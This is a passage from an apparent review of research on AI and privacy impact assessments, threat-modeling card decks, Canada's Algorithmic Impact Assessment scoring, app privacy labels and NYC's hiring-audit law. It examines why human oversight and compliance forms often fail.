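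The method may therefore have helped mainly by giving people a reason to bring up familiar fixes and a way to argue for them. Some of the city's staff apparently already knew the fix and got it accepted once they had connected it to a specific threat, which is a little different from what either supporters or skeptics of card decks usually expect.

The method did reveal some less obvious problems. Four participants realized that their work depended too much on personal relationships, which could disappear if many people left after an election. They had never considered this a weakness. Asking what would stop something from working can reveal human problems like this one, and many oversight failures are also human problems.

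After 30 days, five participants hadn't adopted the method in their daily work. Four of them said this was because they were too busy with urgent tasks.

### Who feels free to criticize

The New York participants worked on their plans individually with an outside researcher, who removed their names before the leaders judged the plans. Players in a card session have to speak in front of their colleagues, and sometimes their boss.

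In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied discussions of AI ethics among 16 participants in four groups whose members already knew each other. Two were teams at an American technology company, one was a team at a European media streaming company, and the fourth was an activist group concerned with policing and prison technology. Each group spent an hour and a half playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a game modeled on party games such as Apples to Apples. Players combine a card naming an automated product, such as autonomous food delivery, with a card naming a user or event, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts. They then discuss what could go wrong.

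The groups discussed invented products, so the study didn't test whether a deck improves a team's own system. In interviews afterward, all but one participant compared the game with ethics discussions in their normal work. These comparisons showed why a team might not mention a problem its members can see.

Managers were one reason people were reluctant to raise concerns. One participant brought up the exploitation of workers during the game but said she wouldn't have done so with managers in the room. Another was relieved that nothing said in the game would affect next month's pay. Status among colleagues also mattered. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted herself when she thought an engineer was mistaken: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong." She had also been told she was too negative at work, and she was saving her disagreements for the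 subjects she cared about most.

A manager's presence doesn't always silence people. One of the corporate teams played with its manager, and her subordinates said they could speak freely. But criticism was already part of this team's job, which was to evaluate the ethics of the company's products.

Participants also said their teams treated only some problems as relevant. Engineers sometimes dismissed a concern as an edge case that would never happen. Teams moved quickly toward problems with a technical solution, and some people left ethics to a specialist committee. When someone at one company pointed out the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that the company had told them to use the models.

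A team reviewing the refund agent could face the same difficulty. The supervisor knows she can't read 300 requests a day carefully, but she may say the reviews are going fine if the manager who set her workload is at the table. The team won't see the problem in a data flow diagram, because it shows only that requests reach her. The team could let people write down their concerns before the session and have someone else read them out.

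A card can also make it safer to raise a subject, because a developer who reads out a printed question isn't choosing to be difficult. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a checklist can help individual advocates in this way, but they worry that a list also makes anything it omits easier to dismiss. One participant said her company's internal ethics tools contained narrower questions than the game, such as whether a system used protected demographic information. A deck that covers privacy and security but has no cards about staffing could make the supervisor's problem seem even further out of scope.

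### Whether talk in a game carries over to work

The participants spoke freely partly because the products weren't real. One participant had attended earlier ethics exercises where people discussed invented cases openly but became defensive when the conversation turned to their own projects. Another complained that teams often had good conversations but struggled to turn them into something usable.

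Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to lead directly to changes in products. This is plausible, but they based it on people's accounts of past discussions and expectations about future ones. They didn't follow any product after the game, and the game wasn't designed to produce a list of repairs. A team that plays LINDDUN GO on a diagram of its own system at least ends up with a record about a system it can change.

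The researchers did find a less direct benefit. A card reading "Random Crashes" prompted one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never told them this. Other players discovered that colleagues shared their concerns, and one said the game had helped her see who her allies were. An engineer who knows that two colleagues agree with her may find it easier to object to a launch six months later. A researcher who only checks which threats the team fixed after the session would miss this effect.

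People may be more honest when discussing an invented system, but a team can act only on findings about a real one. A team could start with an invented case to get people talking and then apply the same cards to its own diagram, though none of these researchers tested that order.

### Why changes followed in some places

The Norwegian students used the cards on their own projects but reported no direct influence on development, so using their own projects wasn't enough to make teams change them. The New York participants had other advantages. Their whole job was to protect computer systems, so security measures didn't compete with product features such as gift wrapping. Their leaders learned the same method and read the plans. They also put the resulting work on a board where everybody could see its progress.

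The teams' different jobs may explain more than the difference between cards and worksheets. Most AI product teams are closer to the agile projects, because they have to deliver features and safety is one demand among many. An AI company's security or safety staff would be closer to Cyber Command. A company that gives both groups the same deck may find that only the safety staff act on it.

Evidence from Ericsson, the telecommunications company, also suggests that resources matter. Tøndel and colleagues describe a study of a development process there in which teams analyzed security risks more often and in smaller pieces. The study reported that the company handled risks more cost-effectively than before and that teams solved more problems themselves. But the process also gave teams more security resources, so the improvement can't be attributed to more frequent analysis alone.

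The New York results also varied with who had the power to act. Cyber Command could install its own sensors and require a second person to approve changes to firewall rules, and it did both within 120 days. Participants had also recommended tighter control of physical access to network equipment and better protection for systems up to 50 years old. Cyber Command depended on other agencies and companies for these changes, and was still working with them after 120 days. Similarly, the shop's developers could add a refund limit in an afternoon but would need a manager's agreement to hire a second supervisor.

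## Interviews and observation inside organizations that use assessments

The New York staff had volunteered to plan their city's defenses, and their leaders wanted the results. Most people who complete an assessment are required to, and they also have a product to finish. Researchers' interviews with these people and observations of their work help explain how an assessment can produce only a document.

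### A helpful team and indifferent data scientists

Before developing the sticky stories, Nahar and colleagues studied a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, totaling about 22 hours, and interviewed five people. They had intended to strengthen the organization's governance with better templates and checklists, but found that data scientists largely ignored the existing templates.

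One data scientist filled in the part of her system's design template about data sources, which she needed for her current task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory. One team completed its templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately replied that there weren't any.

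More support probably wouldn't have fixed this. The organization's governance team for responsible AI already coached the data scientists, broke the work into steps and checked on progress. The data scientists still did the minimum, and only when their managers asked them directly. Responsible AI came up just once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team was invited to.

Some of these people may have been right about their own projects. Nahar and colleagues don't report independently assessing the projects' risks, and some software has little to assess, as the Norwegian student projects showed. But the researchers suspected that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender. If a project involved neither, people dismissed the subject and could miss risks to privacy or safety. The study covered only one organization, and the researchers couldn't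 record meetings or observe informal conversations, where people may have discussed risks more.

### Assessments that come after the decisions

Privacy professionals describe similar problems with timing. In early 2025, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 of them in 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. Most had worked on at least ten assessments, and a few on hundreds. Five said assessments mostly happen as an afterthought, and one of them pointed out that this makes things harder to change.

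Suppose the online shop's form arrives a week before launch, after engineers have connected the refund tool to the payment company. Adding a $200 hold would require them to change and retest finished code, while writing a sentence about the supervisor's daily review would take a minute. Whoever fills in the form therefore has a strong incentive to describe the existing design as favorably as possible.

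For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. The practitioners wanted the checklist's questions to come at moments when their teams already paused, so the researchers organized it by stage of development, from the first idea for a system to its operation after launch.

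Participants expected the last stage, monitoring fairness after launch, to be difficult. Their teams typically tracked a released product's performance, popularity or revenue, but not its fairness, even if they had assessed it before launch. An oversight checklist would have the same problem, because a supervisor may start approving refunds carelessly only after months of routine work.

An assessment can also come too early, as the LINDDUN GO team found when its diagram lacked details the team needed. Repeating the assessment as the design develops would help with both problems, and one privacy professional did this in every round of agile development. But six of the 26 said organizations don't review assessments after completing them.

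### One author who doesn't know the system

The privacy professionals described a more solitary process than a card session, where a developer who knows that an arrow is missing from the diagram may be at the table. One said that in 99% of cases an organization gives its data protection duties to a single person. Another usually saw one businessperson complete the whole assessment, occasionally contacting other teams for specific information. Sometimes the person writing it is a lawyer without technical knowledge.

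Half of the participants used a short screening assessment to decide whether a project needed a full one. One warned that somebody who doesn't understand the project may wrongly report little or no risk on the screening form, in which case the project could skip the full assessment. Another objected to broad yes-or-no questions, such as whether a project uses personal data, because it is too easy to answer "no". Separate questions about names, biometric data and so on make relevant data harder to overlook. Similarly, a form about oversight could ask who can stop a payment and how quickly.

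Of the 21 participants who discussed whether the people affected by a system take part in its assessment, 11 said that they rarely or never do. One participant's clients saw no reason to include them, and other participants mentioned cost and confidentiality. Six participants did consult employee councils. At the shop, a council might pass on the supervisor's complaint that she can't read 300 refund requests a day. A manager filling in the form alone might not know about the complaint or might prefer to leave it out.

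Participants also made little use of established methods. The tool they mentioned most often came from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, but 14 of the 26 participants used methods developed for their own organization or clients. Of the 22 who explained how they identified risks, half relied on brainstorming, discussion or professional experience. One participant preferred threat modeling because assessments "don't necessarily get to the real problem".

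Researchers have rarely tested how well published methods work in practice, so a homemade method isn't necessarily worse. Practitioners in the fairness study wanted to adapt the checklist to their products. Madaio, Chen and colleagues similarly note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail a team needs. But a method that depends mostly on its user's experience won't help much with a threat that person has never encountered.

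### No owner for the fix

Even a well-informed assessment author may have nobody to pass the problem to. Eleven of the privacy professionals discussed checking whether an organization had put the recommended measures in place. Six said they followed up, and one had secured the right to use independent auditors. The other four had little or no view of what happened, or weren't involved at that stage. Many participants were consultants, whose work may end with a list of recommendations. One participant said that organizations set the completed assessment aside and eventually forget it.

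In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found similar confusion among 30 machine learning practitioners. Very few said their organization had clearly assigned responsibility for harms. Some thought developers were responsible, while others named executives, an ethics committee or whoever had requested the model. Participants often said that they could point out a harm but that the people requesting the model had the final say on using it.

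A determined developer can try to raise concerns when no step in the process calls for it, but doing so can be hard on them. One practitioner who worked with Madaio and colleagues felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no such step. Another said, "I get paid to go fast." Some feared that pressing the issue would hurt their careers.

These practitioners wanted leaders to make fairness an official priority and include it in the goals used to judge teams. One suggested giving a vice president a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red. The vice president could respond to a red rating by providing time or staff to fix the problem, but the manager would also have a reason to make a red project look yellow.

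### Little cost for a weak answer

Participants in the same study worried about this kind of gaming. One said that any checklist item with a number to reach would be easy to satisfy without making the product fairer. The researchers included no such thresholds in their checklist. They instead instruct teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms, hoping to start a discussion. This avoids one way of cheating but makes a lazy answer harder to reject, because a team can say it scrutinized its plans after talking for five minutes.

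Reviewers don't necessarily catch weak answers. Twelve of the 26 privacy professionals had no explicit criteria for deciding whether an assessment was good enough, and nine judged it partly by whether it was complete. One said a template can ensure that people enter the required information, but not that the information is correct. Another said it was very hard to know how accurate the answers were without testing them, and that many privacy teams lacked people with auditing experience. A reviewer without explicit criteria or auditing experience would probably accept "the supervisor reviews refunds daily" without checking whether the supervisor can stop a refund. Seven participants thought regulators enforced the rules weakly.

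In a study of fairness toolkits, Balayn and colleagues saw people accept weak answers in an assigned task. These toolkits are software packages that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and can adjust the model to reduce the differences. Participants talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The ten who had no practical experience with fairness methods then got a tutorial on a toolkit and a second, similar task. They started to discuss unfair results, which hadn't come naturally to them before, so the toolkit and tutorial seem to have raised their awareness.

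But 12 of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value, including six of the ten newcomers and two of the 11 most experienced. They applied every available measure without considering what it meant, or approved a model once it had acceptable results on certain scores, which were often chosen arbitrarily. The toolkits had no noticeable effect on whether people considered other kinds of harm, such as the harm of using a model for this purpose at all.

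Conversation seemed to help more. Ten participants had discussed fairness at length with researchers or people from other fields, and all ten chose measures to suit the case. One newcomer said the interviewer's questions had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. People who seek out such conversations may already be more thoughtful, but these results support using a card deck in a group rather than alone.

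A company may also have no reason to want better answers. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that symbols of compliance have started to replace real privacy protection. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on discrimination law to explain why. When a law is vague, a company's compliance staff decide what it means in practice. They tend to interpret it as a matter of avoiding lawsuits and fines, and create policies, training and records for that purpose. Judges and regulators then accept these as evidence that the company has obeyed the law. A company concerned only with its own risk can treat an impact assessment as another such record.

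A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the privacy programs he had seen focused on risks to the organization, such as fines and having to testify before Congress. Several of the professionals interviewed in 2025 likewise saw privacy impact assessments as focused on the organization, although some said the EU's version was about risks to the people whose data the organization processes.

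This focus would make a company better at noticing oversight failures that lose it money than ones that save it money. The form would probably cover the refund agent paying out too much, but it may have no question about who would notice if the agent wrongly rejected honest customers.

Waldman develops this argument in a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, where he argues that people who complete assessments get used to thinking that privacy law consists of filling out documents. He told the privacy scholar Solove that technology companies are good at reducing legal processes to "check-box compliance". He conducted 125 interviews for his book on the subject, which is reviewed in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. Interviews on that scale are good evidence of how people inside these companies think about compliance, but they can't show how often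 a completed form left a bad design unchanged.

More forms could make the problem worse. The EU's AI Act requires a separate assessment of fundamental rights for some high-risk systems, and one of the privacy professionals warned of "assessment fatigue". Combining the assessments would avoid some repetition, but one participant thought the combined document might run to 100 pages. Another said nobody would answer a thousand questions in a spreadsheet and wanted software that showed only the relevant ones. A third welcomed additional assessments, believing that IT staff were very reluctant to do the right thing without them.

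### How a form can help someone who wants a change

Despite these problems, people who want their company to act often want a formal checklist. Madaio and colleagues' participants thought it would let them raise a concern without seeming like troublemakers. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which can stop a release. One explained that a busy team first drops work that isn't part of an official process, however much its members care about it. If fairness were on a required checklist, it would be harder to drop.

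One participant had seen this happen with accessibility, the work of making products usable by people with disabilities. Once the company had a checklist, the requirements were clear and even one person could ask for a review. Teams had previously shipped products despite accessibility problems, but now they delayed the release. This is only one person's account, and leaders had also made accessibility a priority.

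Twenty-four of the privacy professionals also described benefits to organizations. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, eight mentioned a clearer view of what the organization was doing, and six mentioned greater awareness of data protection. The clearer view can matter a lot in a large company, where managers may not know about a risky project until someone has to describe it on a form. Nine participants also said assessments help organizations identify and reduce risks to the people whose data they use.

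A record can also put pressure on a specific person. In one participant's organization, senior leaders have to formally accept any high risk that a team can't reduce in time. A leader who had to sign off on the refund agent without a stop button might pay to add one instead. If she signs anyway and customers lose money, she can't easily claim that nobody told her. Two other participants said they would block or stop a project if the risks were too high.

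Waldman accepts part of this argument, noting that describing privacy as a risk to the company can persuade executives to take it seriously and give privacy staff a say in important decisions. A critic quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) went further, calling the claim that assessments aren't working a "false conclusion".

The organization that Nahar and colleagues observed had both advocates and forms, but its data scientists could mostly ignore both. The accessibility advocates, by contrast, could hold up a release. A form therefore seems to give an advocate much more influence when the team needs a satisfactory answer before it can continue. Even a mandatory form needs somebody who can reject a bad answer. Many of the privacy professionals worked with legally required assessments, and some still saw them treated as box-ticking.

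### What people can't report about their own assessments

These interviews give poor estimates of how common each problem is. Five privacy professionals said assessments are mostly an afterthought, but the researchers' table of challenges lists late starts for only three participants (about 12%). Such counts depend on what came up in conversation and how the researchers classified it. The interviewers also recruited through their own professional networks, and people who spend their careers on assessments may be unusually aware of their value and their faults.

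Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study mostly described what they expected a fairness checklist to do. They commented on drafts and on storyboards of teams using one, but the researchers had not yet tried the finished checklist with teams. The participants' comparisons with accessibility and privacy, however, came from experience.

Interviewees, like people who answer surveys about privacy assessments, don't know what would have happened without the form. An engineer may dismiss it as paperwork without knowing that a manager canceled another project because of it.

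The 2025 interviewers included on their list of questions whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but they don't report how many participants said it had. That number would have depended on what participants remembered and were willing to admit. An auditor with access to the completed assessment forms could compare them with the systems they describe.

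## Official records of mandatory assessments and checks on their answers

Some governments make departments or companies publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can read the answers and sometimes compare them with the systems. Canada's federal government, which has one of the most detailed schemes, requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. The answers produce a score that determines how much human involvement and outside review the system needs.

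### How Canada's questionnaire produces a score

The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to manage it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System, including who built it and who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
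| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data, including personal information | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

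The scoring has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169 and look up the impact level.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists each level's duties in an appendix. The table shows the ones that matter most for oversight.

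| Level | Score | Human involvement | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | People must intervene at set points and make the final decision | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
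| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Same as level III | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the department's top civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers.

### What one mitigation point can change

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for emergency housing grants. The software's raw score is 54%, or about 91 points, so it starts at level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, the software stays at level III, but with 62 points, a 15% deduction lowers the score to 54 × 0.85 = 45.9%, which is level II.

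The software may now reject an applicant without a person making the decision. The department no longer needs its deputy head's approval, and the employees who oversee the system no longer have to take training courses. The department still needs a peer reviewer, because both levels require at least one expert.

The deduction can lower a system from level III to level II only if its raw score is below about 59% (50 ÷ 0.85 = 58.8), and from level IV to level III only if its raw score is below about 88%. Most systems will therefore have the same level with or without the deduction, but for those near a boundary it can determine whether a person has to be involved at all.

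Rewarding departments for adopting protective measures is reasonable because they need some incentive, but the measures that earn the reward may have little to do with the duty it removes. Points for securing data and completing a privacy assessment count toward the 62, although neither measure would help anyone notice a wrongly rejected applicant. Points for audit trails and appeals, which are more relevant, also count.

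The official instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for a mitigation question, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for a risk question, where an unknown risk adds the fewest points. With 84 risk points (49.7%), for example, the housing system would be at level II, and one more question might add three points and move it to level III (51.5%). If nobody in the department knows the answer, the system stays at level II, which gives the team a small incentive not to find out.

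### Peer review of the answers

Canada's rules address some of the problems that privacy professionals described in interviews. A department must complete the assessment when design begins, rather than after all the decisions have been made, and again before launch to check that the answers match the system its engineers built. It must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

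At impact level II and above, someone outside the project checks the answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers start by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. The final report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch.

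The reviewers' independence has limits, though. The department chooses them, may pay them, and supplies the documents they read. They should get access to the model "where possible", but they don't have to reproduce its results. A senior official considers their report before launch, but under this guide a critical review can't stop the launch, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary, and is encouraged to publish its own response.

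Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that underestimates its score enough to land in level I also avoids the check most likely to catch the mistake. One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine learning system for employment insurance. Its raw score of 30 put it at level I, so the department didn't have to get a peer review or notify the people affected. On the current scale, 30 points is about 18% and level II starts at 44 points, so a few small errors in the answers wouldn't have changed the outcome.

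The system identifies claims that would stay the same if officers recalculated them, so that officers can work on other files. If a client asks about a file, officers recalculate it. This may be a sensible way to avoid pointless work, and the low score may well be right. But if the software wrongly sets a file aside, this safeguard depends on the client noticing the error, and a person who is owed money may not know to ask.

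### How many assessments departments have published

In the scheme's early years, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had submitted only one assessment and that National Defence had failed to do one. *AI Governance on the Ground* (World Privacy Forum, 2024) counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. A Treasury Board official conceded to the World Privacy Forum that the assessments' quality was uneven.

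Canada's government uses far more AI than the 22 assessments indicate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the federal AI register released in November 2025, which lists 409 systems in 42 organizations. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, which is not a valid compliance rate because the counts are 15 months apart and the directive does not cover every registered system. It covers only systems in operation that make administrative decisions or related assessments about clients. Of the registered systems, 44% were still in development and 86% were for internal use, and many internal tools make neither kind of judgment.

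Some do, however. One registered system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. An officer makes the decision, but the software influences what the officer reads. Calculating the compliance rate requires going through the register and deciding which systems the directive covers. Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely specified how workers learn to interpret a system's outputs or recognize its failures, so the register does little to show whether the human involvement works.

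Officials have also found problems with the process. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies list periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among its challenges. The government amended the directive in April 2023, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that departments must now publish the assessment and the peer review's findings before launch. Publication can help people outside government object while a change is still possible, if they hear about it in time.

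### Accurate answers that omit a harm

An accurate published assessment can also miss something important. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined a Canadian system that sorts temporary resident visa applications by risk. They compared the department's assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The official documents emphasized transparency, safeguards and limited impacts, but applicants couldn't tell how officials had reached decisions, so they compared cases and tried to work out the rules. Long waits disrupted their plans, and the researchers concluded that the assessment didn't adequately capture this harm. Asking how long a decision's effects last doesn't show how long people wait for the decision.

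People who post on Reddit about visas aren't typical of all applicants, and those with bad experiences probably post more. An applicant also can't easily tell whether the sorting system or an overworked officer caused a delay. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a gap in the questions than of harm from the software.

The same immigration department also uses Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files into simplified views for officers. Lawyers complained that officers who used it issued generic refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool that makes no decisions and isn't AI. But the directive defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment, so it could still apply to Chinook. Someone has to decide whether it does before anyone starts on the form's questions.

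### Two American agencies under the same law

The same legal duty can have different effects. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to assess the privacy impact of new systems that collect personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled this duty when each planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Strangers might be able to read such chips from a distance without the holder's knowledge.

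The State Department's privacy assessment did little to shape its plan to add chips to passports. The department received more than 2,000 public comments, nearly all of them negative. It then added shielding to the passport cover and a lock that opens only after a machine has read the printed page. These changes improved the design, but outside criticism seems to have done more to prompt them than the assessment did.

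Homeland Security considered privacy more thoroughly in US-VISIT, its program for recording foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to people and their positions. Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer whose post Congress had created, staff with varied expertise, privacy specialists working inside its programs, and outside advisers examining its work. A privacy specialist who attends a project's regular meetings can object to a chip's design months before anyone fills in the form.

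This fits the interview evidence that a form helps most when someone has the knowledge and standing to use it, but a comparison of two agencies can't show how much each of these factors matters. Homeland Security was also new and under intense public scrutiny, which may have made its leaders more careful. The research also drew on few interviews. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* lists four for Bamberger and Mulligan's later work on the department, with a chief privacy officer and three former employees.

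### Newer duties in the United States and the EU

American agencies now have a similar duty for AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and provide human oversight. The assessment must include the results of an independent review and a formal acceptance of the remaining risk.

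The memorandum required agencies to comply by April 3, 2026 and to stop using high-impact systems that didn't meet its requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies have to report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish summaries of them. Those summaries can show which requirements an agency has waived, but not whether its completed assessments are accurate or whether it wrongly decided that a system was not high-impact.

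The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these organizations must describe who it could affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a regulator of the results. EU data protection law is stricter in one way because, as Iwaya and colleagues explain, an organization must consult the regulator before processing the data if its data protection impact assessment finds a high risk that it has no adequate measures to reduce.

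These AI assessments are not yet due. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted amendments on June 29, 2026, that postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement until December 2, 2027. The best available experience comes from pilots of a Dutch assessment with a similar purpose. Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended clarifying how the Dutch assessment relates to the others that organizations must complete. Privacy professionals also want more guidance on this.

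The Dutch recommendations also encourage government bodies to coordinate their assessments, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. This could save a lot of work on questions about the algorithm itself. Answers about oversight are riskier to copy, because one town may have two employees checking 50 cases a week while another has one employee checking 500.

### What apps do and what their labels disclose

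Researchers can rarely compare an assessment's answers with the system they describe, but they can for smartphone apps. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to answer questions about what data their apps collect and how they use it. The App Store shows the answers to users as a privacy label. Researchers can run an app, record what it sends over the internet, and check whether its label is true.

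In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) studied 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22% were labeled as collecting no data. Roughly 80% of those apps contained at least one tracking library, which is code from another company that can collect data about users. More than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened.

An app can contain a tracking library without using it, and Apple doesn't require developers to disclose every kind of data that leaves a phone, so these figures don't mean that 80% of the labels were false. Contact with a tracking server is stronger evidence than the presence of a library, though it doesn't prove that the company kept any data.

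In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent and the apparent purpose of sending it. Some labels left out data that the apps collected, some gave the wrong purpose, and others gave only part of it. The test could miss data that an app sends only in situations that didn't arise during testing. The researchers also had to infer the purpose, because they couldn't see what companies did with the data on their own servers.

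Google's app store has similar labels. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of them. This is a weaker test because it compares two documents, and the label might be the more accurate one.

Some developers may lie on these forms, but many probably don't know the answers. A developer who adds an advertising library to an app may not know what data it collects. A card or questionnaire could help by prompting the developer to check the app's libraries, but only if somebody does so before answering.

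Answers about human oversight would be harder to check than privacy labels. A researcher can record an app's internet traffic in an afternoon without the company's help. But to find out whether a supervisor reads refund requests carefully, an auditor would need access to the shop's records and perhaps to the supervisor.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect on July 5, 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using an automated tool to screen candidates. They must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

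The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Discrimination lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. The law works mainly by making these numbers public. It doesn't require the tool to meet any threshold or the employer to change anything after a bad result.

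Few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. By September 2024 only about 25 companies had filed audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and the city had taken no enforcement action.

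A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because some of the 391 employers may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decision-making, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applied to them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An employer can argue that a recruiter makes every decision, even if the recruiter almost always follows the software's ranking. That argument becomes less true as human oversight weakens, but outsiders can't easily test it.

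The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using theirs or decided the law didn't apply to them.

The law affected some employers before anyone enforced it. Columbia News Service reported that some had avoided automated hiring tools altogether. Most of the evidence on card decks and assessments doesn't show a change in practice like this. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, since human recruiters can discriminate too.

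In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to Langley and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

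Both groups examined the same companies, so differences between employers can't explain the gap. But the 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. The 32 companies are also a tiny part of the city's employers, so the audit can't show how common violations are. The audit is much better evidence that one reviewer can miss most of what another would question in a company's published documents.

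Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors also found problems with how the city took complaints and little effort to look for violations without them. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because a candidate who never gets the required notice may not know that software was involved, so the worst violations could produce the fewest complaints. The city agreed to most of the auditors' 13 recommendations.

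City agencies have to report on their own AI as well. In August, City & State (2026) covered another state audit, which faulted the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more carefully or just using more AI, and it doesn't show whether they left any tools out.

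## Projects and AI models that were changed, stopped or let through after an assessment

Most public registers record an organization's answers but not what it did with the system afterward. For a few projects, journalists, regulators, judges or researchers have reconstructed more of what happened, including who had the power to refuse.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2021 Amsterdam began testing Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. Officials wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights, according to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The model was trained on past cases and used 15 data points, and a city employee checked the applications it selected.

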